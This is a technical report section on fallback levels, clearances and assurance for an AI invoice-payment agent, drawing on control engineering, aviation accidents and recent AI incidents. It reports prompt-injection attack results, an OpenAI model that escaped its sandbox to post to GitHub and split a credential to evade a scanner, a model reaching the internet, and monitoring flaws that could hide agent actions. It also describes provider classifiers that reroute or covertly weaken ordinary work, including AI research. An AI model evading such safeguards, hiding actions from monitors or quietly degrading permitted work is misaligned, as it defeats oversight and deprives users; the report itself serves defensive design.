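The agent must not be able to clear its own restriction. As with payment approvals, the gateway has to verify who gives the clearance, and it should not read clearances from any mailbox or log that the agent can edit.

Hostile text can also reach the people and programs that investigate an incident. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for agents with six phases, one of which is incident recovery. An attacker may, for example, plant an instruction in a recovery record so that the repair remains incomplete. Across all phases, attacks succeeded in 12.6% to 80.9% of runs, depending on the model and harness. In one combination, the agent identified a security risk in 92.2% of runs, yet the attack succeeded in 54.7%. An agent's statement that it has recognised the attack and will ignore it is therefore poor grounds for a clearance.

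Who can restore full service may depend on what was suspected. In *Beyond Zero* (2026), a security design for companies, a user can lift some restrictions by passing a challenge. Others remain until the security team has investigated, which may include interviewing the user and their manager. The invoice company could let the approver clear a false alarm about a known supplier but require security staff to lift a restriction caused by an altered bank tool, since an approver with a queue of payments to finish has a reason to lift it quickly.

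### What evidence a clearance needs

Someone has to identify the cause and show that it is gone. Deleting the malicious invoice is not enough if the agent has already copied its content elsewhere. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested this with agents whose memory still returned a withdrawn policy. In 62 runs, a first agent made an unsafe decision because of the policy and recorded the decision in a journal. A second agent, asked an ordinary question, repeated the decision in 42 of those runs, although it had never retrieved the policy. Filtering what the second agent could read reduced that number to 13.

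The tools were decoys, so the test measured attempted actions, not real damage. Even so, the result means the company has to inspect the agent's notes, saved drafts and memory before it restores the bank tool. A guard placed at the tool did no better in this study than no defence, so the company should clean the stored text rather than rely on a later check to catch its effects.

The search also has to include other agents. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes that after a violation, the system should identify every result that depends on the unauthorised access and flag for review any that people have already received. If a false email changed a supplier's account number, for example, the purchasing agent may have copied that number into its own orders. Clearing only the invoice agent would leave the false number in use.

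The invoice table can represent a latch without a new level. For outside text, the condition becomes

T = the current check passes ∧ every recorded incident has a clearance

If the gateway can't read the incident record, it treats the second part as false. The agent then stays at the lower level until someone repairs the record.

### Scope and steps

A clearance should cover only the incident someone has investigated. If the company clears an alarm about one supplier, an alarm about the bank tool should remain in force. LoopHarness keeps a single risk value for the whole run, so an operator cannot tell from that value alone which restriction is safe to lift. The company can instead keep a separate latch for each supplier, tool and outside agent. Separate latches also limit the disruption from a malicious email, if the company can show that the email influenced only one supplier's payments.

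The narrowest clearance permits one action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes permission that a person or a separate set of rules grants for one operation and that expires after the call. The company could use this to let the agent pay one urgent invoice during the investigation without restoring its general ability to make payments.

Restoring service in steps lets the company see how the returned tool performs while a person can still catch errors. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests a similar order for new permissions, with limited exploration first and a separate request for each expansion. If the bank tool was altered and then repaired, a first clearance could move the invoice agent from level 4 to level 3, where the approver confirms every payment. A second clearance could allow full service after 300 correct payments.

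If 1% of payments were still wrong, the chance of 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A trial of 300 payments with no errors is therefore reasonable evidence that the error rate is below 1%. At 140 careful reviews a day, the trial would take a little over two days. It would not detect a tool that misdirects only payments above €50,000 if it included no payment that large, so an investigation is still needed alongside it.

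### How OpenAI restored access to a long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a stepped return to service after real incidents. In limited internal use, a model built to work alone for long periods had repeatedly got around its restrictions. In one task, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment and then published them on the code-sharing site GitHub. In another, a scanner blocked an access credential, so the model split it into two pieces and reassembled it later.

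OpenAI paused internal access and built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that examines the model's whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited internal access with the monitoring in place. Several weeks later, on 20 July 2026, it reported no serious circumvention since access was restored.

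This return was based on tests of the suspected cause, which are much better evidence than a period without incidents. But OpenAI gives no detection rates, and it assessed its own model. It also notes that a replay does not always reproduce the unwanted action, because the model behaves partly at random and the reconstruction is imperfect. A replay without an incident can therefore mean that the model did not try the action again. Another weakness of the monitor is that the user who decides whether to continue a paused session also wants the task finished.

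The restored access covered monitored internal use, and safeguards in one setting do not protect another. In the same month, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI states in its August 2026 technical report that its production guardrails would have identified the incident as unsafe.

OpenAI kept internet access barred when it ended a later pause in training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access in September. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October.

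The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. If the invoice company required independent evidence before granting a clearance, a supplier's own report of a repair would not be enough.

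## Whether a degraded level can itself be assured

When the invoice agent drops to a lower level, something has already failed, and the company now relies on that level. Control engineers justify this kind of reliance by letting an unverified controller run a machine only while a simpler, verified one could still take over safely. Part of this method carries over to agents, but a language model with fewer tools is still unverified.

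### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the method in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral thesis Sha supervised, describes Sha's Simplex architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha illustrates this in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with an example of two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot. The fast program runs first, in an isolated environment where it can reorder the items but not add, delete or change any. A small checker then confirms that the result is in order, which takes much less work than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The output is therefore always correct, even if the fast program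 has errors.

The controller of a moving machine is harder to check, because software often cannot determine whether a command is correct. Simplex uses an easier test. It lets a command through if the simple controller could still keep the machine stable afterward. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated flight-control software and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. While the sophisticated software is flying, the aircraft should stay within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

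### Handing over while recovery is still possible

A machine can be beyond recovery before it has broken any safety rule. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash. If the car travels at speed v, its brakes slow it at a rate a, and they take a time t to respond, it needs a distance of at least

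D = v t + v² / (2a)

A machine moving at 20 m/s, with braking of 8 m/s² and a delay of half a second, needs 10 + 25 = 35 metres to stop. A monitor that hands over control 30 metres from an obstacle is too late, even if the brakes work perfectly. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common remedy, which is to shrink the region where the complex controller may operate. The size of the reduction depends on how fast the machine's state can change and how long the monitor takes between checks.

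Handing over too early interferes with normal work, so the time available for a handover can be short. The F-16 fighter has a system that takes control from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers used the results to decide that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remain for a successful recovery. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn and his aircraft dived more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This is the system's only manoeuvre, and engineers could verify it in advance.

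A true-or-false condition may not show how long it will stay true. In an example from *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (Malik, 2026), a vehicle's safety certificate is valid for another 19 milliseconds, but computing its replacement takes 20. Software that checks only whether the certificate is valid will start the computation, and the certificate will expire before it finishes. Malik's proof of safety also requires engineers to show beforehand that every state in which the fallback might start lies inside the fallback's safe region.

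The invoice agent's condition H has the same gap. An approver who leaves at 18:00 is still on duty at 17:58 but cannot finish a three-minute payment check before leaving. If the gateway reads its conditions once a minute, a margin like Malik's would allow a new confirmation request only when more than four minutes of the approver's shift remain.

### ASTM F3269

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns the method into an architecture for uncrewed aircraft. ASTM is an American organisation that publishes technical standards. The unverified part, which may use machine learning, is the "complex function". Four verified parts surround it:

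- An input manager checks incoming data for errors and inconsistencies.
- A safety monitor watches the complex function, the aircraft or both.
- One or more recovery functions produce commands intended to keep the aircraft in a safe state.
- A switch passes on the output that the monitor has selected.

The standard distinguishes the bounds that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. Crossing a bound counts as a failure of the whole arrangement, so the engineers use the bound to derive a threshold that the aircraft would reach first.

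Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain how engineers determine where the arrangement works. At every operating point, such as a particular speed and height, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a suitable recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe:

covered operation = monitored operation ∩ recoverable operation

If either part is missing, the engineers must develop it or forbid operation at that point. The monitor, switch and recovery functions also need the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed on its own, so a company cannot protect a critical function with a backup it has only casually tested.

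Coverage also matters for payments. If the gateway can check domestic account numbers against a trusted register but has no register for foreign ones, foreign payments are outside its coverage. The company has to find another way to check them or stop the agent from handling them.

Two recoveries can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. One design deals with the most urgent danger first, so the aircraft climbs and may cross the boundary. With an integrated design, the aircraft could climb while staying inside the boundary, but this design costs more and takes longer to develop.

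### Which part of an agent can serve as the simple controller

In the invoice agent, the language model is the complex function. The gateway monitors and switches, and its recovery function is to refuse a call. Refusal is simple enough to check thoroughly. With six conditions and five kinds of action, the company's decision table has 2⁶ × 5 = 320 entries, and a test program can check the gateway's decision against every entry. Account numbers and amounts have too many possible values to test this way, but the company can analyze the rules mathematically, as AWS does when comparing two rule sets.

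This evidence remains useful when the company changes its language model. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to reverify the safety mechanism when they change the primary controller. A new model could write worse drafts, but it could not make the gateway pass a call that the rules forbid.

In Simplex, the complex controller loses control of the machine after the handover. At level 4, however, the invoice agent's model still reads invoices and writes drafts, and it can copy a fraudulent account number into one of them. Verifying the gateway proves that the agent cannot send the payment, but not that the draft is correct. The model stops contributing only at level 5, where employees take over.

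Engineers can sometimes use an unverified backup controller if a monitor checks what it proposes. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that such checks can replace advance verification. In designs of this kind, the backup proposes a complete manoeuvre, and the monitor accepts it only if it stays within the safety limits and ends in a known safe region. If the next proposal fails the check, the machine carries out the last accepted one. In one of the paper's case studies, this prevents collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally issue unsafe commands.

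The invoice company can check drafts in the same way. The gateway could save a draft only if the payee, account number and amount match the supplier record and purchase order, and otherwise leave the invoice for an employee. This works where the company can write an exact test, but it has none for whether the model's note to the approver is misleading.

All these proofs also rely on a description of the system being controlled. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee becomes invalid if the real system differs significantly from its mathematical model. The gateway's rules depend on one payment call moving the stated amount once to the stated account. If the bank changes what the call does, the money can go elsewhere even though the rules are still provably correct.

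### Six claims for each level

Sha requires engineers to verify three properties of a Simplex system: faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, the simple part runs on time, and the simple part works despite the faults the engineers assumed. An agent's service levels also depend on people and on detecting changes in outside services, so the safety argument for these levels needs six claims.

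The table rates the evidence the invoice company could collect for levels 3 and 4. "Strong" means the company can prove the claim or test nearly all of it. "Moderate" means its tests leave known gaps. "Weak" means tests have shown frequent failures or the company cannot observe what matters.

| Claim | Level 3: every payment confirmed | Level 4: read and draft only |
|---|---|---|
| The level's own hazards are acceptable | Weak, because people approve many harmful requests | Moderate, because no money leaves but drafts can be wrong and data can leak |
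| The company detects the failed condition | Strong for a screening outage, weak for hostile text | Strong for an absent approver, weak for new code behind an unchanged bank tool |
| The switch comes in time | Strong for payments not yet sent, weak for those already at the bank | The same |
| The agent cannot bypass the restriction | Moderate, because the rules are provable but a forgotten route may exist | The same |
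| The people it relies on are available | Moderate, because the company can measure presence and workload but not attention | Strong overnight, weaker as unpaid invoices accumulate |
| The triggering failure has not disabled the level | Weak until the company has traced shared services | The same |

The detection claim has a limit that a better model cannot remove. Wu and colleagues prove that if everything a monitor sees is statistically the same in an attack and in a harmless case, it raises an alarm equally often in both. For example, a fraudster's request to change a supplier's account number may look exactly like a genuine one. A monitor that catches 95% of such false requests will also flag 95% of the genuine ones. To tell them apart, the company needs evidence from outside the message, such as a call to a phone number it already had on file.

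Bypassing is easier to rule out for a known action than for an effect. The company can prove that the gateway blocks the payment tool, but it must search its systems to establish that no other credential can move money. That search must also cover data leaving through tools labeled read-only.

The last claim concerns common causes of failure. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex protects a machine only if the safety controller and the switching logic run in every control cycle. An operating system fault that crashes either one removes the protection. In the invoice company, the screening service and the approver's confirmation screen might use the same login provider, so an outage there would both stop screening and lock out the approver. If the gateway uses the staff timetable to determine whether the approver is present, it will choose level 3 even though nobody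 can confirm a payment.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, the F-16 system must not roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground because of a navigation failure. The requirements therefore prevent an automatic recovery if a supporting subsystem has failed. The pilot then loses the protection, but the failure does not trigger a dangerous manoeuvre.

A level is safe only if all six claims hold, so small doubts about each claim add up. If each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is about 26% when the claims are independent, and can be as high as 30% when they are not.

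### What the company can prove without trusting a model

Wu and colleagues give a mathematical limit on how many unauthorized irreversible actions an agent can take under LoopHarness. The expected number in one episode is at most

B + m − 1 + m/d

The letters have these meanings:

- **B** is the budget of suspicious irreversible actions. The software halts the agent when its count reaches B.
- **m** is the largest number of irreversible actions that can take place in one round of work.
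- **d** is the lowest probability that the checking component detects a round containing an unauthorized action that the rules accept. A detection halts the agent.

Suppose B = 3, m = 2 and d = 0.5. Each unauthorized action that breaks the rules adds at least one to the count. The count can be 2 at one check, just below the budget, and up to two more of these actions can occur before the next check. At most 3 − 1 + 2 = 4 of them can therefore occur in total.

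The rest of the formula covers unauthorized actions that satisfy every rule, such as a payment to a fraudulent account already in the supplier records. If the checking component detects at least half of the rounds containing such an action, it makes its first detection after at most 1/0.5 = 2 such rounds on average. Each round can contain two actions, so this part of the formula adds at most 4 actions on average.

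| Unauthorized actions | Limit | Example | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules recognise them | B + m − 1 | 4, in every episode | A complete gate and a reliable counter |
| The rules accept them | m/d | 4, on average | The same gate and the assumed detection rate |
| Both | B + m − 1 + m/d | 8, on average | All of these |

The limit of 4 for actions that the rules recognise does not depend on trusting a model, so it would hold even if the checking model cooperated with the attacker. It holds only if every irreversible action passes through the gate and no restart, rollback or attack can lower the counter. If the agent can also pay through a bank website, the calculation does not cover those payments. A gateway that evaluates the same rules before an action takes effect could block the action and reduce the limit below 4.

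The limit for actions that the rules accept is only as reliable as the estimate of d. Suppose the checker detects 90% of crude attacks but only 10% of well-disguised ones. An attacker will choose the disguise, so the correct value is d = 0.1, and the total rises from 8 to 4 + 20 = 24. Even with d = 0.5, some episodes can be worse than the average. By Wu and colleagues' formula, the probability that ten or more such actions occur before a detection can be as high as 6.25%.

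They tested the checker against 18 variants of attack, using attackers who knew the defence. The system countered at least 51% of attempts with each variant, or at least 39% when the checker used the same model as the agent. No attack achieved its final aim. Wu and colleagues warn against using these rates as values for d, because the rates cover all attempted attacks, not just the unauthorized actions that the rules accept.

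The company can reduce its dependence on d by writing more precise rules. If a rule forbids payments to any account that changed in the past week, more fraudulent payments will break a rule, and the software can count or block those payments without judging the agent's intentions.

The limit does not grow with the number of rounds in an episode, but each new episode starts with a new budget. If employees restart the agent ten times without finding the cause, the eleven episodes have a combined limit of 88 actions in the example. The formula also limits only the number of actions, not the amount of money. Eight payments of €50,000 would total €400,000, whereas a rule that caps each payment at €2,000 would limit the total to €16,000.

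### What testing can add

Tests can provide evidence where proof is impossible, but a clean result leaves room for a surprising number of failures. If p is the true failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

ARGUS recorded no violation in 576 enforced runs, and for n = 576 the limit is about 0.52%. If each of the invoice agent's 240 daily payments were like one of those runs, that result would still be compatible with about 1.2 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one payment in 10,000 fails, the company would need about 30,000 runs without a violation.

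The calculation assumes that runs are independent. Suppose that 576 runs consist of 12 tasks repeated 48 times each, and that repeating a task always gives the same outcome. The company then has only 12 independent results, and the upper limit is about 22%. It would learn more from testing new kinds of invoice than from repeating the same tasks.

Each level also needs its own tests, because tests at full service are weak evidence about a level where a tired approver confirms payments or the model must work without its usual tools. If the company divided 576 runs equally among four levels, each would have 144, and the limit for each would be about 2.1%.

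Testing alone is an impractical way to show that failures are very rare. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes statistical certificates for AI systems and discusses a failure limit of one in a billion with 99% confidence. Confirming that limit would take about 4.6 billion independent tests, even if none failed. The paper suggests calculating the number of tests with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for the error in an average. That formula gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ tests.

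A test result also applies only to the conditions tested. *Bounding the Black Box* links its certificate to a runtime monitor, which can trigger a fallback when the surroundings no longer match those conditions. The invoice company could similarly treat invoices with a new layout or language as outside its tested range and send them to an employee.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls entered a reduced mode called alternate law, which lacks the normal protection against stalling, a loss of lift that occurs when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle.

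The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, and the crew did not recognise the stall. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The BEA found that the pilots had no training in flying the aircraft manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

The fallback relied on people who were present but unprepared, and the original failure had also made the information they needed confusing. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings and silenced the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the correct response, but it could make the warning return.

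Other crews had kept control after similar losses of airspeed, but that did not show that every crew would. Level 3 of the invoice agent has the same weakness if an approver normally relies on the screening result to judge a payee. When screening fails, the gateway sends the decision to the approver without the information that usually supports it. The company has to provide another way to check the payee and let the approver practise using it.

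### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). California's Department of Motor Vehicles described the attempt to pull over when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

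Cruise said in its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The software therefore directed the car to leave the traffic lane when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software.

Pulling over usually reduces danger, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another collision. Here the manoeuvre added to the woman's injuries because the software had misidentified the situation that triggered it. The fallback needed its own safety condition, that nobody was under or against the car.

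An office agent can make the same kind of mistake if its fallback changes something. For example, the fallback might restore a supplier's previous account number after every fraud alarm. If the alarm is false and the supplier has closed the old account, the next payment won't reach the supplier. It is safer to hold payments to that supplier until someone has checked.

### Fault-injection drills

In a fault-injection drill, engineers cause a failure to see whether the system enters the correct level and works there. Drills matter most for levels that the company rarely uses, because a defect can go unnoticed until someone needs the protection.

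A standard approximation in reliability engineering shows the effect of the interval between drills. If hidden defects appear at a rate λ, and each drill finds and removes them, the protection is unavailable for a fraction of the time close to

λT/2

where T is the time between drills. A defect that appears once in five years on average gives λ = 0.2 a year. With annual drills, the protection is missing about 10% of the time, and with monthly drills about 0.8%. The formula counts only defects that the drill can find.

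The invoice agent enters level 4 every evening when the approver leaves, so the company regularly sees that route working. It learns nothing about whether the gateway would detect an altered bank tool, which should lead to the same level. A drill for that failure could use a test copy of the bank tool with no access to real money:

1. Engineers change the tool's code without changing its description.
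2. They record whether the gateway notices and how many payment calls pass before it does.
3. They try to pay through every other route they know.
4. They check that drafts remain available and that the responsible employee receives an alert.
5. They restore the original tool and confirm that full service returns only after the required approval.

Level 5 needs occasional drills in which employees process a few invoices by hand without the gateway, using its stored record to avoid duplicates. The company may discover that an important password is stored in a system that the same failure would make unavailable.

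Drills also have to be realistically large. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked in smaller outages before the San Francisco power cut produced a backlog. A drill with three payments would not reveal what happens when 240 arrive for one approver. The company can first increase the load in a copy of the system, then run a small drill in normal service with staff ready to end it.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

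Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by interaction with people or other systems. Providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans.

The word "may" leaves providers free to use other measures. The article doesn't specify what a fail-safe plan must contain, how quickly it must take effect or how often it must be rehearsed. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't expressly require a separate figure for each reduced mode. These duties start on the same dates as those in Article 14 and probably wouldn't cover the invoice agent either.

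## Whether customers and operators accept degraded levels

The company loses some of the agent's work when the agent runs at a lower level, even a well-tested one. The amount lost depends on how often the agent enters the level and what it can still do there. It is harder to establish whether people will accept that loss, because most of the evidence comes from coding agents and factory machines.

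### How often an agent would be degraded

An agent with many conditions loses full service often, even if each condition almost always holds. Suppose an agent needs n conditions, each true for a share a of the time, and the conditions fail independently. All of them hold for a share

A = aⁿ

With a = 0.99 and n = 12, the agent has full service 88.6% of the time (A = 0.886). It spends about 995 hours a year at lower levels, although each condition fails for only 88 hours. The table varies these inputs, all of which are invented.

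| Conditions for full service | Time at full service | Hours a year below it |
|---|---|---|
| 12, each true 99% of the time | 88.6% | 995 |
| 6, each true 99% of the time | 94.1% | 513 |
| 12, each true 99.9% of the time | 98.8% | 105 |
| 12 at 99%, four of them with a substitute | 92.2% | 680 |
| 12 at 99%, all of them with a substitute | 99.9% | 11 |

As with the two screening services, a condition with an independent substitute fails only 0.01% of the time.

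The agent would have full service 88% of the time if the 12 conditions never failed at the same time, and 99% if they always failed together. Shared services can therefore reduce the hours an agent spends degraded, even though each failure may spread to more agents.

A single weak condition can matter more than all the others. If the approver is on duty for 50 of the 168 hours in a week, full service is available only about 27% of the time, even if each of the other 11 conditions holds 99% of the time. Slow clearances also reduce full service. A condition that holds for 99 hours on average and then fails for one is true 99% of the time. If a latch keeps it false for ten hours instead, it is true only 90.8% of the time, and full service drops from 88.6% to 81.3%.

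Narrower restrictions leave these percentages unchanged but reduce the work lost. If each failure stops only 10% of the agent's work, the agent loses at most 12 × 1% × 10% = 1.2% of its work across all 12 conditions. For a buyer comparing two agents, the work each one loses is therefore a better measure than the time it spends at full service.

### What a confirmation is worth

The company can compare the cost of a degraded level with the loss it prevents. Suppose that a failed screening check raises the chance of a wrong $5,000 payment by 0.4 percentage points. The added expected loss is

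0.004 × $5,000 = $20

Confirmation is therefore worth $20 a payment if the approver catches every additional wrong payment, and less otherwise. The next table uses the invented detection rates from the earlier payment example, 60% for a careful three-minute check and 20% for a hurried one. It also assumes the approver's time costs $1 a minute.

| What the company does | Cost of the approver's time | Added loss that remains | Total per payment |
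|---|---|---|---|
| Pays without confirmation | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| Has the approver check carefully | $3 | $8 | $11 |
| Has the approver check in a hurry | $1.75 | $16 | $17.75 |
| Holds the payment until screening returns | $0 | $0 | the cost of the delay |

If a day's delay costs less than $11, the company does better to hold the payment than to have someone confirm it. For smaller payments, a careful check may not be worth the time. It breaks even at

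$3 / (0.6 × 0.004) = $1,250

These figures cover only money lost on the payment itself. If the law forbids paying a sanctioned person, the company can't treat a $300 payment to one as a $300 risk, and it should hold the payment regardless of the calculation.

### Users who switch prompts off

Many users of coding agents have decided that confirmation is not worth their time. Anthropic's data on Claude Code from June 2026 show that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, a share that was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. By Anthropic's count, 5% had a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43% had rules that let Python or similar programs run, which in practice allow almost as much.

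A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, with permission prompts off, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some of these sessions may run in isolated environments where a mistake does little damage, so the figures don't measure how many people take serious risks.

Users who stop approving each step may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. Experienced users let the agent work alone for longer, sometimes for more than 40 minutes, but also interrupted it more often during complex tasks. Interrupting the agent suits programming better than payments, because users can't stop a payment that has already been sent.

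A company that buys an agent can make the choice for its staff. For example, administrators of Claude Code can fix one permission mode for the whole organisation. In auto mode, a second model reviews risky actions, and Claude Code ignores user rules broad enough to let any code run. Auto mode never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, but users who are free to change modes can switch to another mode to run them.

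Restrictions that rarely interrupt people seem easier to accept. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May 2026 have included a blocked action. Anthropic also reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, but this may be because more productive programmers are more likely to choose it.

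### Defeated safety devices on machines

Factory workers were bypassing the protective devices on their machines long before AI agents existed. Germany's statutory accident insurers suspected this from their accident investigations but had no reliable estimate of how often it happened. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) therefore asked roughly 1,000 workplace-safety experts for their general assessments and examined about 200 machines in detail.

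KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), which summarises the study, reports that people had temporarily or permanently defeated around 37% of protective devices, on recent machines as well as old ones. The figure is 20 years old and counts devices, so it can't be compared directly with the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start without prompts.

The reasons for defeating safety devices are more useful for designing agents than the percentage. There was often no safe way to set up a machine, adjust it or find a fault. Someone who has to watch a moving part while adjusting it can't do so if opening the guard stops the machine. KANBrief concludes that designers should reduce the incentive to defeat a device by paying more attention to what users need.

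DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, says that manufacturers, standards writers, operators and operators' superiors must work together to prevent this. It later surveyed 839 people reached through channels such as trade fairs, seminars and social media, so the sample may over-represent people who already care about the subject.

At the invoice company, an employee might pay an urgent invoice through the bank's website because the agent is at level 4, which is the equivalent of removing a guard. That payment isn't screened or entered in the gateway's record, so the agent may later pay the invoice again. The employee has less reason to bypass the gateway if a check that takes a few minutes can clear a single urgent payment.

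### OpenAI's rerouting of flagged requests

Providers also impose reductions that the customer did not choose. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as its first model with high cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated classifiers look for signs of suspicious cyber activity, and OpenAI sends high-risk requests to the older GPT-5.2, which still answers the user but is less able to help with an attack.

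OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic, but began it when only a test version of the command-line program showed users a notice. Other versions were due to follow within days. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a forum post from 12 February, a paying customer says the service suddenly became slower and felt different. The customer switched on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering.

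OpenAI planned to add notices to every version of Codex, according to *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on its developer forum. One participant complained that users could no longer really choose their model.

Legitimate programmers also triggered the classifiers. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, points to dozens of public reports of false alarms and says that ordinary development work frequently causes them. The reports show that false alarms happened but not how often, because nobody knows how many affected users didn't report them.

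OpenAI can reroute all of an account's requests after its classifiers repeatedly flag some of them. If they flag 1% of a programmer's requests, rerouting the whole account also affects the other 99%. OpenAI said it planned to move to request-level checks in most cases, which would reroute only the flagged requests. Users can also regain access by verifying their identity, but this gives OpenAI little evidence about what any particular request will do.

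### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback

Anthropic sells its Claude Fable 5 model with a similar fallback. Classifiers check each request, including files and search results that the user didn't write. If a classifier flags the request, one of Anthropic's Opus models can answer instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists the affected subjects, which include offensive cybersecurity and much of the biology that could serve both medicine and weapons. Users see a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it.

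After an automatic switch to Opus, the conversation stays there until the user switches back. Users can turn automatic switching off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Anthropic describes the safeguards as intentionally broad and doesn't recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research. Life-science organisations can apply for verified access to the company's most capable models, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

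A notice meant for a person may not reach a program. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that when evaluators tested Fable 5 through Claude Code, the switch to Claude Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log entry. Evaluators who didn't search the logs could credit Fable 5 with answers that Opus 4.8 had written. A company that compares agents by their results could make the same mistake.

Customers objected much more strongly to a hidden restriction. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic's policy was to make it less effective on requests related to developing advanced language models. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's system card, a long technical document, but users would not have been notified during a session. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called the approach "shockingly hostile".

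Anthropic soon apologised and made the restriction visible. It told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the developer Willison (2026) welcomed the disclosure but still wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

When degradation is hidden, users also can't tell whether a bad answer comes from a safety restriction or an ordinary mistake. If the invoice agent silently switched to a weaker model, the approver wouldn't know to check its drafts more carefully.

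### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI paused some of its own work after a research model escaped onto the internet in September. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI's safety case rested on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. When the first assumption failed on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the affected training run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and done more tests.

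OpenAI has resumed at least part of that work. On 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, it restarted reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scored attempts) and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had said that it would not resume training the model involved in the incident.

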